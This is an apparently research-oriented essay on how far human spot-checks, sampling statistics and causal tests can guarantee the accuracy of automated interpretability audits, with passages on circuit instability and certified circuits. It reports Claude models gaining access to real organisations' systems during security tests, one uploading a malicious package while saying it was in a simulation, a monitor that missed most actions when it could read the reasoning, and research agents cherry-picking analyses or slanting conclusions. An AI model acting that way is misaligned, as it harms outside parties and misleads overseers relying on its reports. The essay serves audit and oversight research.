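People can check some of an interpreter's labels against the evidence without relying on another model's judgment. They can read only a small share, since sparse autoencoders now yield between 100,000 and 10 million features per model, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). Published checks are often tiny. For example, two researchers rated 40 features in *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes an agent that explains both what activates a feature and what the feature does.

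By checking a random sample of labels, even a small one, reviewers can put an upper limit on the share of all labels that are wrong. This is the only guarantee the check provides, and the limit is higher than a sample with no errors might suggest.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a fraction p of all labels is wrong, and a reviewer checks n labels chosen at random. The chance that all n are right is

P(no errors found) = (1 − p)ⁿ

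If some value of p would make a clean result less than 5% likely, the reviewer can reject that value with 95% confidence. The highest value that remains possible is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a million labels, at ten minutes per check.

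| Labels checked, all right | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong labels this allows | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 17 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 |

So a reviewer could read carefully for about a week and find no wrong labels, and there could still be 10,000 of them. For 99% confidence, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.6/n. If the reviewer finds one wrong label, the bound at 95% confidence is about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it is about 6.3/n.

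The size of the dictionary hardly affects the error rate that a sample can rule out, but the same rate means more wrong labels in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, 300 checks that found no errors would still allow an error rate of 1%, or 340,000 wrong labels.

### Ten labels in a million

An auditor may not care about most of those errors. A wrong label on a punctuation feature does little harm, but a few wrong labels on features related to deception could hide what the auditor is looking for.

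Suppose ten labels in a million matter, and reviewers check 10,000 at random. Each important label has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, reviewers would have to check about 259,000 labels, which would take about 24 person-years.

Veterinary scientists have a similar problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of an infection. In a review, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, which is impossible. Vets instead choose a "design prevalence", a low level of infection they want to be able to detect, and calculate how likely their testing is to detect infection at that level. An auditor can do the same by deciding, before drawing a sample, the smallest number of bad labels that would matter.

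### Reviewers who miss errors

So far, the calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees a wrong label always notices. If reviewers notice only a fraction q of errors, each check finds one with probability pq, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nq)

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that the standard veterinary formulas also account for imperfect tests. If a check catches a wrong label only half the time (q = 0.5), 300 clean checks are consistent with up to 20,000 wrong labels in a million, instead of 10,000.

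Expert reviewers can do much worse than that. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in published trials and asked 607 peer reviewers to assess them. On average, the reviewers found 2.6. If people checking labels did no better, 300 checks that found no errors would still be consistent with up to about 35,000 wrong labels.

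#### Why plausible explanations get through

Reviewers often see the same evidence that misled the interpreter. The label "expiry dates on food" will seem to fit someone who sees only the feature's strongest examples, because the examples about visas and special offers are among the weaker ones. In a review of AI-drafted medical notes, *For the record* reports that omissions may be especially hard to catch, since the reader has to notice what is absent. Labels that are too narrow may be hard to catch for the same reason.

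Some faults can't be seen in any single label. Kim and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but doesn't activate in some arbitrary cases, where another feature activates instead. A label can also be accurate but fit many other features equally well, so it doesn't identify its own. For these faults, q is close to zero when people read one label at a time, and a larger sample doesn't help.

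Seeing the AI's answer can also change a reviewer's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

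Researchers studying a model's behaviour can be misled in a similar way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry while writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepted that the model really believed this.

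Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the transcript, with stronger evidence that the environment was real. Claude's actions barely changed unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An AI monitor had the same weakness, flagging about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

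#### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers may also miss more errors when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. People demand more evidence before reporting a target, though they don't become worse at telling targets from other objects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and that the effect is hard to reduce.

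Reading labels is a different task, so these miss rates may not apply. But if the effect occurs there too, q will fall as interpreters improve, and auditors who assume a constant q will be overconfident when errors are rarest.

#### Measuring q

Auditors can estimate q by mixing labels they know are false into the sample. This also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. In the research on image search, short blocks with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets in the longer blocks that followed.

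Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimate of q is then 60%, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 47%. If q is 47% and reviewers find no errors in 300 ordinary labels, up to about 21,000 labels in a million could still be wrong. This bound combines two uncertain results, so its confidence level is 90% rather than 95%.

The planted errors also have to resemble natural ones. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 experts an AI's scores for teaching videos, planted errors among them, and warned the experts that the AI could be wrong. The experts' ratings of how much they agreed with each score separated planted errors from correct scores with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. Each planted score differed from the AI's original by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the researchers excluded errors that people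 couldn't verify from the video. Subtler errors would probably be harder to detect.

These experts had first rated every video without seeing the AI's scores. People checking labels could likewise examine the texts that activate a feature, including those that activate it only weakly, and write their own label before reading the interpreter's.

### Choosing which labels to check

A fixed number of checks can produce a more precise estimate if auditors first divide the labels into groups with different error rates. This is stratified sampling. Reviewers check a random sample from each group, and the auditor weights the results by the size of the groups:

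estimated error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Here w is a group's share of all labels, and e is the error rate that reviewers find in the sample from that group. The interpreter's own confidence could define the groups even if it is badly calibrated, because the estimate uses confidence only to sort the labels.

How auditors divide the checks among the groups strongly affects the error in their estimates. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. Equal division wasted many checks on groups that contained few answers.

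Looking for rare but serious errors calls for the opposite approach of oversampling a small group where those errors are most likely, as disease surveillance does. In an example from *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, animals in a high-risk group are five times as likely to be infected. Testing 17 animals, 80% of them from that group, gives the same chance of detecting the disease as testing 50 animals, 10% of them from that group.

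The gain can be much larger for labels. Suppose a search flags 20,000 of a million features as possibly related to safety, and this group contains eight of the ten labels that matter. Reviewers check 9,000 labels from the flagged group and 1,000 from the rest. Their chance of seeing at least one important label is about 99%, compared with about 10% if they had picked all 10,000 at random. But if the search missed all ten, their chance is only 1%, which is worse than picking at random. If an AI does the flagging, the 99% figure depends on the AI being right about where the problems are.

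A sample like this contains far too many flagged labels to represent the whole dictionary, so the auditor can't use its raw error rate. The auditor can correct the imbalance by weighting each checked label by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a label with a one in ten chance counts ten times. This works only if every label had some chance of being selected.

Human checks can also correct labels rather than estimate how many are wrong. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), the AI labels some items and experts label the rest, with a guarantee that the final error rate will probably stay below a chosen limit. According to *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), the method uses a small number of expert labels to set a certainty threshold, and experts label every item on which the AI's certainty is below it. A limit of 1% would still allow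 10,000 wrong labels in a million, and these could include the AI's confident mistakes about deception.

### Prediction-powered inference

An AI grader can judge every label, but its judgements may be biased. People can judge only a few. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine the two kinds of judgement without assuming anything about how accurate the AI is. For an average, such as the share of labels that are wrong, the estimate is

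θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the AI's grade for a label (1 if it judges the label wrong, 0 if right), and y is the person's grade. The left-hand sum is over the N labels that only the AI has graded, and the right-hand sum is over the n labels that a person has also graded. The estimate is the AI's average grade plus the average correction people made to its grades.

As an example, suppose an AI grades a million labels and people check 1,000 of them at random, with these results:

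| | Person: wrong | Person: right |
|---|---|---|
| AI: wrong | 30 | 10 |
| AI: right | 25 | 935 |

The AI missed 25 errors and raised 10 false alarms, so the average correction is (25 − 10) / 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. If the AI judged 4.2% of the remaining labels wrong, the estimated error rate is 4.2% + 1.5% = 5.7%.

Using the AI's grades makes the estimate more precise. People found 55 errors in 1,000 labels. Those checks alone would give an estimated error rate of 5.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Including the AI's grades reduces the margin to about 1.2 points. Matching this without the AI would take about 1,500 human checks.

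A poor grader makes the estimate less precise. If the AI had marked 4% of labels wrong at random, the margin would have grown to about 1.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the AI. In the version set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a weight λ multiplies every AI grade:

θ̂ = (λ/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − λf(xᵢ))

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the AI is biased. *PPI++* chooses λ from the data, but Choi and colleagues cite studies showing that this can add considerable uncertainty when there are few human grades.

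The method requires that the checked and unchecked labels come from the same population, and that the AI's grading not depend on the human grades used for the correction (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 2025). An auditor who adjusts the AI grader's prompt until the grader agrees with the reviewers therefore needs a new set of human grades for the correction.

Spot-checks also measure the error rate as people would judge it. If reviewers and the AI both accept a false label, the correction for that label is zero. The usual margin of error can also be misleading when errors are very rare. If reviewers agree with the AI on all 1,000 labels they check, the calculated margin is almost zero, but by the rule of three, people could still disagree with the AI on up to 0.3% of all labels, or 3,000 in a million.

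Choi and colleagues studied another correction, which first uses human checks to estimate how often an AI judge accepts right and wrong answers. They tested 56 pairs of models, in which one model judged the other's answers to exam questions. Even under idealised conditions, the judge saved human work in only six pairs. On a second set of questions, which included images, it saved no human work in any pair. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but correcting its verdicts took about four times as many human checks as having people grade a random sample. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could be right most of the time without being good at spotting the wrong ones.

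### Reviewers who stop when they are satisfied

The rule of three assumes that reviewers decide how many labels to check before they start. In practice, reviewers may look at the results as they go and stop when they seem good enough.

Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, and a company requires 300 checks in a row to find no mistakes. One batch of 300 has about a 5% chance of being clean. If reviewers fix any mistake they find and start again with a new batch, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten batches is clean. A report that mentioned only the clean batch would make the 95% guarantee look valid when it wasn't.

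An anytime-valid method gives a range for the error rate that reviewers can update after every check. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of ranges:

P(the true rate is in the range after every check) ≥ 95%

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against each possible error rate. To test the claim that 1% of labels are wrong, the gambler starts with $1. Each right label multiplies the money by 0.995/0.99, and each wrong label halves it. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

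0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

In a fair game that starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler reaches $20, the auditor can reject the 1% error rate and every higher rate, no matter how often anyone looked at the results.

This takes 595 right labels in a row, about twice as many as the fixed plan requires. But reviewers don't have to decide in advance when to stop, and a mistake doesn't end the test. With one wrong label, the gambler needs 733 right ones in total.

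*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of betting with AI judgements. AI judges grade each item as it arrives, and the method sets the probability of sending it to a person. This probability is higher when earlier checks suggest that the human verdict is hard to predict. The method weights the human grades to correct for this selection and uses the AI grades to reduce noise.

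On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range to ten percentage points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. The saving is worthwhile, but a ten-point range is far too wide to establish that an error rate is below 1%.

The simulations of biased judges matter more for alignment audits. The researchers shifted the judges' grades in one direction, made their errors highly correlated, and made them all fail on the same 8% of items. The ranges remained valid each time because the guarantee depends on random human checks rather than on the judges' accuracy. Errors shared by the AI judges can therefore widen the range without making it wrong, as long as people can recognise those errors.

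The simulations also included a method that sends people the items on which the AI judges disagree. This was markedly less efficient than choosing items at random. Disagreement among the judges was a poor guide to where human checks would be most informative, and it misses items on which they all make the same mistake.

### What the guarantees assume

The checked labels prove very little on their own. If reviewers check 300 labels out of a million and all 300 are right, they can be certain only that at least 0.03% of all the labels are right. Any stronger conclusion depends on how they chose the 300.

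People who spot-check labels have to draw their sample from all the labels that their conclusion covers. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search system, five medical experts used the labels of 30 neurons to predict whether each neuron would be active on a passage. Their combined answers were right for 27 of the 30. But the researchers had drawn those neurons from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result doesn't show how accurate the labels of lower-scoring neurons are.

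The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same, because Gao and colleagues assume that every item comes from one fixed distribution. An auditor needs a new sample if the company retrains the subject model, changes the interpreter or its prompt, or starts applying the labels to a new kind of text, such as jailbreaks when the original sample came from ordinary web pages.

Finally, the interpreter's errors must not depend on which labels people will check. An interpreter that could predict which labels people would read could make those more accurate than the rest. The same gap can arise without any bad motive, for instance if engineers keep improving the interpreter's prompt using the same features that reviewers later examine. The safest procedure is to finalize all the labels first and then choose the sample with random numbers that neither the interpreter nor its developers can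 predict.

#### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic's review of its security tests shows how an incomplete list can undermine a large search. The company examined 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, relying on an AI agent to search the many transcripts. It reported the three incidents in July 2026.

The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was due to investigate the incidents independently. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early form of Claude Opus 4.6.

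Even a careful check of all 141,006 original runs would not have revealed this incident, because it was not among them. To test whether a list is complete, auditors need a second source, such as network logs or a list that another team compiled independently.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The new search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. It provides much stronger evidence than the original search did. However, finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the scan.

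People could check a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the scan did not flag. If they read 3,000 and found nothing, about 470,000 of the unflagged transcripts could still have a problem. Random checks can reveal a common failure in the scan, but they cannot rule out a fifth incident.

### A low error rate and a wrong verdict

An auditor needs to know how likely the verdict on the model is to be wrong, and a bound on the rate of wrong labels does not provide this. If 1% of a million labels are wrong and a verdict depends on ten typical ones, all ten will be right about 90% of the time. But the features that matter to an alignment audit may be unusually hard to label, and the 10,000 wrong labels could easily include all ten. The verdict can also be wrong when every label is right, for example if the auditor misjudges how the model uses a feature.

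Meletis and colleagues make a similar distinction for disease. The sensitivity of a testing programme is the chance that it detects an infection that is present. The probability of freedom is the chance that the infection is absent, given that the programme found nothing. Calculating the second requires an estimate of how likely the infection was to begin with. For an audit that never raises a false alarm, the equivalent calculation is

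P(flaw | nothing found) = (1 − s)π / ((1 − s)π + 1 − π)

where s is the chance that the audit would find a flaw if there were one, and π is the chance of a flaw before the audit.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw, and that the flaw would show up only as ten wrong labels in a million. Reviewers who never miss an error check 10,000 labels at random and find nothing wrong. They can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 300 labels (0.03%) are wrong. But if the flaw exists, they had only a 9.6% chance of seeing any of the ten wrong labels, so the chance of a flaw falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

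If the reviewers instead concentrate on the flagged group, and it contains eight of the ten labels, the same number of clean checks lowers the chance of a flaw to about 0.1%. Almost all of that improvement depends on the search having flagged the right features, and the reviewers cannot confirm that by checking labels inside the group.

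## How do errors compound from one automated step to the next?

An automated audit reaches its verdict in several steps, most of which start from the output of the previous step. Spot-checks can limit the error rate of a single step, such as labelling, but the verdict can be unreliable even if every step is fairly reliable.

### A typical pipeline

Arora and colleagues' system for describing circuits already automates the middle of this process, from tracing neurons to scoring the labels of groups. A full audit could start earlier, by breaking activations into features, and would end with a judgement about the whole model. Each step introduces its own kind of error.

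| Step | Characteristic error |
|---|---|
| Decompose activations into features | A concept has no feature, or several features divide it arbitrarily |
| Label the features | The label is too narrow or too broad |
| Find the circuit | The parts chosen depend on the prompts and settings |
| Group the components | Parts with different jobs end up together |
| State the mechanism | The explanation fits the observations but not the cause |
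| Give a verdict | The auditor treats "found nothing" as "nothing there" |

Later steps often can't repair an early mistake. An expert in Kim and colleagues' study noticed a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels looked accurate, but the sparse autoencoder had divided up the words badly, and this became visible only when the expert compared the two features.

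Three experts in that study each sorted the same 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B with the help of a classifier, and judged 45% to 51% of them well explained. They blamed the autoencoder for the failure of another 44% to 47%, nearly always because the activating texts had no common pattern. The interpreter had missed a real pattern in only 5% to 9%. These shares are rough, because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and the classifier's labels for the rest agreed poorly with a reference set of difficult features. But if the shares are even roughly right, a better interpreter would fix only a small part of the problem.

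### Multiplying the error rates

If step i is wrong with probability eᵢ, and the steps fail independently, then

P(every step is right) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

If each step is 95% reliable, a chain of ten steps is entirely correct about 60% of the time, and a chain of twenty about 36%. A six-stage pipeline can easily involve that many steps, since an explanation that relies on ten features needs ten correct labels.

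Real steps are unlikely to fail independently. A more cautious bound holds however their errors are related:

P(at least one step is wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

If each of ten steps has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error is at most 50%. For twenty steps the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. To guarantee that all ten steps are correct at least 95% of the time, an auditor would need an average error rate of no more than 0.5% per step.

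At the other extreme, if all ten steps failed on exactly the same cases, the whole chain would be right 95% of the time. With the same error rates for each step, the chain could therefore be right anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time.

Shared causes push the figure towards the top of that range, but they also make the remaining errors harder to notice. For example, an interpreter that doesn't recognise sarcasm might mislabel a feature for sarcastic praise as "compliments", group it with politeness features and conclude that the circuit makes the model courteous. Each step agrees with the others, so an auditor looking for contradictions will find none.

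The simple model can also be too pessimistic, because one wrong label out of ten may not affect the conclusion. If each step's success rate is measured on cases where all the earlier steps were right, multiplying the rates gives the exact chance that every step is right, even if the errors aren't independent. Some benchmarks come close to measuring rates this way. Haklay and colleagues, for example, gave their agent the correct list of components for each circuit, so the scores don't show how the agent would do with a list that another program had got wrong.

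### What a final causal test can catch

An auditor doesn't have to accept whatever comes out of the last step. Suppose the chain produces a right explanation 60% of the time, and the auditor then runs a causal intervention that 95% of right explanations pass, along with 20% of wrong ones. The chance that an explanation is right, given that it passed, is

(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20) ≈ 88%

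It doesn't matter which earlier step went wrong. But if 60% of wrong explanations pass, the figure is only about 70%, so the test has to be one that a wrong explanation would probably fail.

Some common tests of circuits are too easy to pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits that pass tests of necessity, in which removing the circuit harms the model's performance on the task. When the circuit was made of whole components, removing it harmed performance on other tasks just as much, so passing the test was poor evidence that the circuit was specific to its task.

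A test's result also depends on its direction. Researchers can disrupt a component while the model processes a normal prompt, or restore its normal activation while the model processes a corrupted one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that each method can miss important components. Disrupting one component changes little if another can do the same job alone, and restoring one achieves little if another is also needed. An auditor who doesn't know how the components interact should run both tests.

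### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A causal test can only check a mechanism that somebody has proposed. This limitation matters much more when an audit finds nothing than when it finds a flaw.

One confirmed trace is enough to show that a model has a flaw, as with Claude's Russian replies, but a conclusion that the model has no harmful mechanisms is wrong if the audit missed even one.

The number of places to look can help or hurt. Suppose a harmful mechanism involves k features, the audit has a chance d of recognising each one, and its misses are independent. Then

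P(the audit finds the mechanism) = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If an interpreter has a 15% chance of detecting each of ten features, and its errors are independent, it has about an 80% chance of detecting at least one. A fairly weak tool can therefore do well against a mechanism that leaves many traces. But if whatever makes the interpreter misread one feature makes it misread all ten, the chance stays at 15%.

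Now suppose the model has m separate harmful mechanisms, and the audit has a chance s of finding each one. Then

P(the audit finds all of them) = sᵐ

If the audit has an independent chance s = 80% of finding each of five harmful mechanisms, it has about a 33% chance of finding all five. It is almost certain to find at least one, so it would correctly report that the model has a problem. But if the developer fixed only what the audit found and declared the model safe, there would be about a 67% chance that something harmful remained.

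Nobody has good estimates of d or s when the flaw is deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that measuring a detector's reliability requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have them.

The post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* asks whether people would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One reply in the discussion suggests that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might be hidden.

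This would turn a problem of proof into one of engineering, but it needs explanations good enough to run in place of the model, and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet fell well short of that. The proposal also assumes that people correctly understand the 99.9% they keep, which could include a deceptive mechanism mislabeled as harmless.

### How much do circuits change?

Researchers have studied instability closely in the circuit-finding step. A typical algorithm scores every edge, or connection between two components, and keeps the edges with the highest scores. The score of an edge on a prompt x is

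S = Y(x, with the edge set to its value on x′) − Y(x, with the edge unchanged)

Here x′ is a corrupted version of the prompt, for example one with different names, and Y measures how strongly the model favours the right answer.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced where variation enters this process in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and found it already present in the scores of individual edges. Even when they calculated the scores in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact calculation is slow, so researchers usually use approximations, and with a common one the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The algorithm then averages these noisy scores over a dataset and applies a cut-off, so a slight change in the average can move an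 edge into or out of the circuit.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, the researchers resampled each dataset 100 times, found a circuit each time and compared the circuits in pairs:

J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

The average overlap was 0.56. Two 100-edge circuits with this overlap would share about 72 edges. Newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts produced more stable circuits, with average overlaps of 0.79 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

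Changing the algorithm's settings could matter far more. On the task of picking a later year, the algorithm found a circuit of 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model with one combination of settings, and a circuit of 10 with another. The two circuits shared only three edges, yet they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, giving a different answer from the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts.

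Some of this variation is avoidable noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces a better way to score edges, which produced circuits at least as stable under resampling as those from the existing method. But rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits GPT-2 Small used to match verbs to their subjects. These circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap. The model seems to do the same task in different ways depending on the wording, so collecting more data would not reveal a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues may have seen less effect from paraphrasing because they derived each circuit from an average over a dataset, whereas this comparison used a separate circuit for each prompt.

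An auditor who traces how a model handles a plainly worded dangerous request can't assume that the same circuit handles the request when it is part of a story.

Some circuits are more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models, with up to 4 billion parameters, represent whether something is animate. Circuits from three samples of prompts had overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. This check did not vary the algorithm's settings.

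#### From unstable circuits to contradictory claims

Differences between circuits would matter less if the circuits led to the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether they do, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published implementations on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. Only 7,561 of the combinations produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

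Two of these statements, chosen at random, differed 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations of settings, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Holding the most influential setting constant, the measure used to evaluate circuits, lowered the disagreement rate only to 59%.

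Part of that disagreement is about circuit size, which partly depends on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they pointed to, the disagreement rate fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits contained some information about the model. But two competent analysts could still give a regulator contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. The study covers one small model and one task, and whether larger models would give the same result is unknown.

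### Circuits with guarantees

One response is to search many times and keep the parts that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across a range of settings, in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Two other methods offer formal guarantees, though about different things.

#### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees that small changes to the dataset will not change the circuit. The method works with any circuit-finding algorithm. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the algorithm on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in more than a fraction τ of the resulting circuits, and as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than a fraction τ. It abstains on all other components.

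With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image-model experiments used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. For GPT-2 Small, r ranged from 8 to 59. The larger values come from deleting nearly all the data. On the task of picking a later year, for example, τ = 0.9 and p = 0.99 give r = 50, but each run of the algorithm used an average of one of the dataset's 100 prompts.

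The certified circuits were also smaller, matching the accuracy of ordinary GPT-2 circuits on new prompts of the same kind while using 38% to 75% fewer edges. The extra computation is modest because the method can reuse most of its calculations. For one image model, certification took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary search.

GPT-2 Small, the only language model in the tests, has about 124 million parameters. The largest open model mentioned so far, with 405 billion, is more than 3,000 times bigger. Anani and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger language models but have not tested this. The computing required may be less of an obstacle than the limits of the guarantee, which covers changes to the dataset but not to the algorithm's settings. Those settings had a large effect in Mahale's study. The method will also certify any mistake that the underlying algorithm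 makes on every sample.

#### Provable circuit discovery

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to what an auditor wants, which is that the circuit behaves like the full model. The proof covers every input in a continuous region around some chosen examples, not just the inputs that someone has tried:

|full model's output − circuit's output| ≤ δ for every input in the region

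The algorithm starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time. After each removal, a program called a verifier checks whether the inequality still holds everywhere in the region. If the verifier can't confirm this, the component stays. A related guarantee covers the values researchers substitute for the removed components, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

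Across four image-processing networks, just 10% to 47% of the circuits found by testing sample inputs stayed within the limit throughout the region. All the provable circuits did, and they were only slightly larger.

Finding provable circuits takes much more computation than finding certified ones. An ordinary search took less than a second, while a provable one took about 3 to 90 minutes, depending on the network and the guarantee. These networks had between 8 and 72 components to choose from. The handwritten-digit network has 10,479 parameters, so GPT-2 Small is about 12,000 times larger and the 405-billion-parameter model nearly 40 million times larger. Exact verification is also NP-hard for networks of this type, so no known method is efficient in every case. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they are improving rapidly.

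Even at frontier scale, the guarantee would apply only to inputs close to the chosen examples. For the digit network, this meant each pixel could change by at most 1% of its range. It's much less clear how an auditor should define "close" for language, where changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

The error rates given so far apply when an agent runs the pipeline once and reports whatever it finds. But an agent can also run the pipeline dozens of times and report only the most convincing result.

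If a wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong hypotheses passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the tests are independent. Scores have the same problem. Suppose 20 labels are equally good, but chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the 20 will then score about 5.6 points above their true quality on average. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tried 45 rewordings of a label to gain two points.

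Unstable circuits make it easier to select results that support a favoured account. About 44% of the statements in Mahale's study attributed the behaviour mainly to late layers. An agent that favoured this account and picked at random from the combinations that produced a statement would have about a 94% chance of finding support for it within five tries, and each combination would be defensible on its own.

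Large searches can also select for errors. In a demonstration, Patel and colleagues automatically annotated 1,000 graphs of how a model completed Wikipedia text, then had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but a graph can look interesting because its annotation is wrong. If that were true of 1% of the graphs, the language model could flag many of those ten for review.

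#### Do agents really do this?

The best evidence, from AI agents that analyse scientific data, is mixed. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), frontier agents refused to select results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined agents' logs and code from two AI research projects and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, although 7 of the 11 people surveyed had expected cherry-picking. Two projects are too few to show how common such behaviour is.

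Reviewers reading a finished report may not notice that an agent was selective in its choice of analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas reached different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. Yet AI reviewers checking the methods passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Most of the analyses were reasonable, and the problem was which ones the agents chose to run and report.

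Bias can also enter at the last step, when the agent writes its conclusions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an agent told to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. Its numerical estimates barely changed, but its written conclusions almost always supported the hypothesis. Rerunning the agent's code in an audit would confirm the numbers but miss this distortion, so someone also has to check the conclusions against the numbers.

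#### Correcting for selection

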